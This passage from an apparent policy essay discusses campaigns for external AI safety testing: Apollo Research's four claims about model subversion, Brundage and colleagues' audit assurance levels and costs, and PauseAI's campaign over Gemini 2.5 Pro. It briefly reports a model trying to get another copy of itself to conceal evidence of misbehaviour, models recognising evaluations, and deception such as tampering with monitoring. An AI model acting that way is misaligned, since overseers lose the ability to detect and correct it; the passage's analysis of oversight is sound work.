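The day after, Apollo Research set out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely:

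1. Training did not reward the model for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

This lets readers see which claims the tester examined. "Apollo found no evidence against the third claim" is more specific than "Apollo tested this model", and it gives readers no reason to worry less about biological weapons. The claims can also be proved false. One well-documented attempt would refute the third claim, and the incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour may be examples.

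Some of the claims are easier to check than others. A tester who has read a month of internal logs can refute the third claim but can't prove it, because the model may have done something that the logs don't show. The second claim depends on what counts as a strong evaluation, and models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. Cotra's worry that developers' claims are too vague to verify applies to this claim. A campaign could ask the developer to state in advance what result would make it withdraw each claim. Reed and colleagues found that every system card they checked lacked this detail.

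This approach puts developers at risk of being proved wrong. A company that claims its training didn't reward subversion can be caught out if it did, and false claims about catastrophic risk may soon be illegal in Illinois. Some developers will still accept that risk. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess versions of all four claims in its four-month pilot. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the deal.

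### Asking for a level of assurance

A campaign can also ask for a particular level of confidence and leave the details to the auditors. It could use the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, each of which describes what an auditor could honestly conclude. (These are separate from the three access levels, AL1 to AL3, in the paper on dangerous-capability evaluations.) The cost estimates are very uncertain.

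| Level | Typical length | A conclusion the auditor could defend | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | months at least | the auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
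| AAL-3, high | several years | the company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | the company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A campaign that adopted this recommendation would be asking for something auditors can deliver, at least at AAL-1. The $600,000 price is only 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that Illinois's audit duty will cover. If such a company refuses, it is probably more worried about secrecy or its launch date than about the price.

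The example conclusion for AAL-1 shows how to publicize a test honestly. It includes the length of the test, the kind of access and the one ability the auditor looked for. A three-day test would probably not qualify even for this level, and it would help readers to know that.

However, Pfeuffer's experiment suggests that a developer with an AAL-1 audit might look better if it published no label. The campaign should therefore ask developers to state an audit level for every frontier model, including "none" where no outsider has audited it.

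The campaign should also ask for audit findings to have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. Otherwise a company could still cite a spring audit in the autumn, after connecting the model to tools that the auditor never saw.

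### What to give up first

No developer is likely to accept every condition, so a campaign has to decide how long to hold out. Suppose the conditions raise D from 2 to 4 and cut F from 3 to 1. Leaving the law aside, testing is worth 3 with the conditions and −1 without them. The campaign should hold out even if the developer will almost certainly refuse, because having no test is better than accepting one without the conditions.

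If the weak test does a little good, with D = 2 and F = 1, refusing it means losing that benefit. The conditional demand is then the better choice only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the developer will accept it. For a single release, this second case is probably more realistic, since the model will usually be released with or without a test.

That suggests compromising on the depth of the test before compromising on honesty about it. A tester can still find a serious flaw in eight days, and little false legitimacy arises if readers know how short the test was. Eight weeks of testing may reveal more, but if the tester can't publish, nobody outside can tell what its involvement means. The right to describe the test and the limit on publicity are also among the easiest terms for a developer to accept, because they don't delay a launch or reveal how a model works. If a developer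 won't accept even those, a tester can decline the work, much as Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

This order of priorities would be wrong for a developer whose models were close to causing a catastrophe. Finding the hazard would then matter far more than describing the search for it, and a group might reasonably give up publication in exchange for a long test with deep access and a guaranteed hearing before the company's board.

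### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, targeted Google DeepMind in one of the few public campaigns about outside testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model available at the time, without publishing any information about safety tests. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, Google had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing its models.

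PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a timeline of what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the company hadn't published a model card (Google's name for a system card) because the release was "experimental". Anyone could already use the model for free. A week later Fortune (2025) quoted a spokesperson saying that the model had undergone pre-release testing, but Google didn't answer direct questions about the UK institute. Google published the model card on 16 April without mentioning outside testers. On 28 April it added a reference to "third-party external testers" without naming them.

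PauseAI held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June, which it called its biggest yet. On 29 August it published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 63 British parliamentarians. The protesters and the parliamentarians made the same three demands. They wanted Google to define "deployment" to include any model the public can use, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each model, with the exact dates of their tests.

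Google denied that it had broken its promises. It told TIME that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the UK institute and other outsiders. It also named three of the outside experts for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it disclosed that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March.

Without that last detail, most readers of Google's statement would have assumed that a government institute had checked the model before they could use it. This is about as clear a case of false legitimacy as the public record offers. Yet the statement may still have been accurate. If Google regarded the model as unfinished until its full release in June, the institute did test it during development. The demand for a definition of "deployment" matters because Google's answer may depend on it.

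None of the three demands would have made Google test anything. Google could have met them all by announcing that no outsider had seen a model and that its safety report would follow in six months. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the request as simple, "just that Google honour the promises they've already made", and those promises required little more than an explanation.

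Still, accurate information about testing prevents misplaced trust, so the demands were more useful than they look. In the decision test's terms, the campaign left D near zero but may have reduced F, because readers learned that the British government's testers hadn't seen the model in time. A demand for an outside test before release might have achieved less. If Apollo, Dreadnode or Vaultis had worked on the model before 25 March, Google could have replied that it had already arranged such a test.

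The campaign did not obviously change Google's practice. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with the British government that included deeper collaboration with the UK institute. The company described this as research into subjects such as explainability, not a promise to hand over models before launch. Nothing in the announcement ties it to the protest or the letter. A commitment to name testers and give the dates of their tests would have been better evidence that the campaign had worked.

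Its effect on the chance of a law is harder to judge. PauseAI hoped that holding Google to its promises would help future regulation pass. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and called for "real regulation". This approach avoids much of the danger of displacement, because the campaign presented the voluntary system as a failure while asking Google to honour its commitments. If Google had complied in full, that argument would have been harder to make.

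The timing was poor, because the British government had reportedly already delayed its plans to regulate AI in order to stay closer to the Trump administration. Only 14 of the 63 signatories were members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest came from the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.
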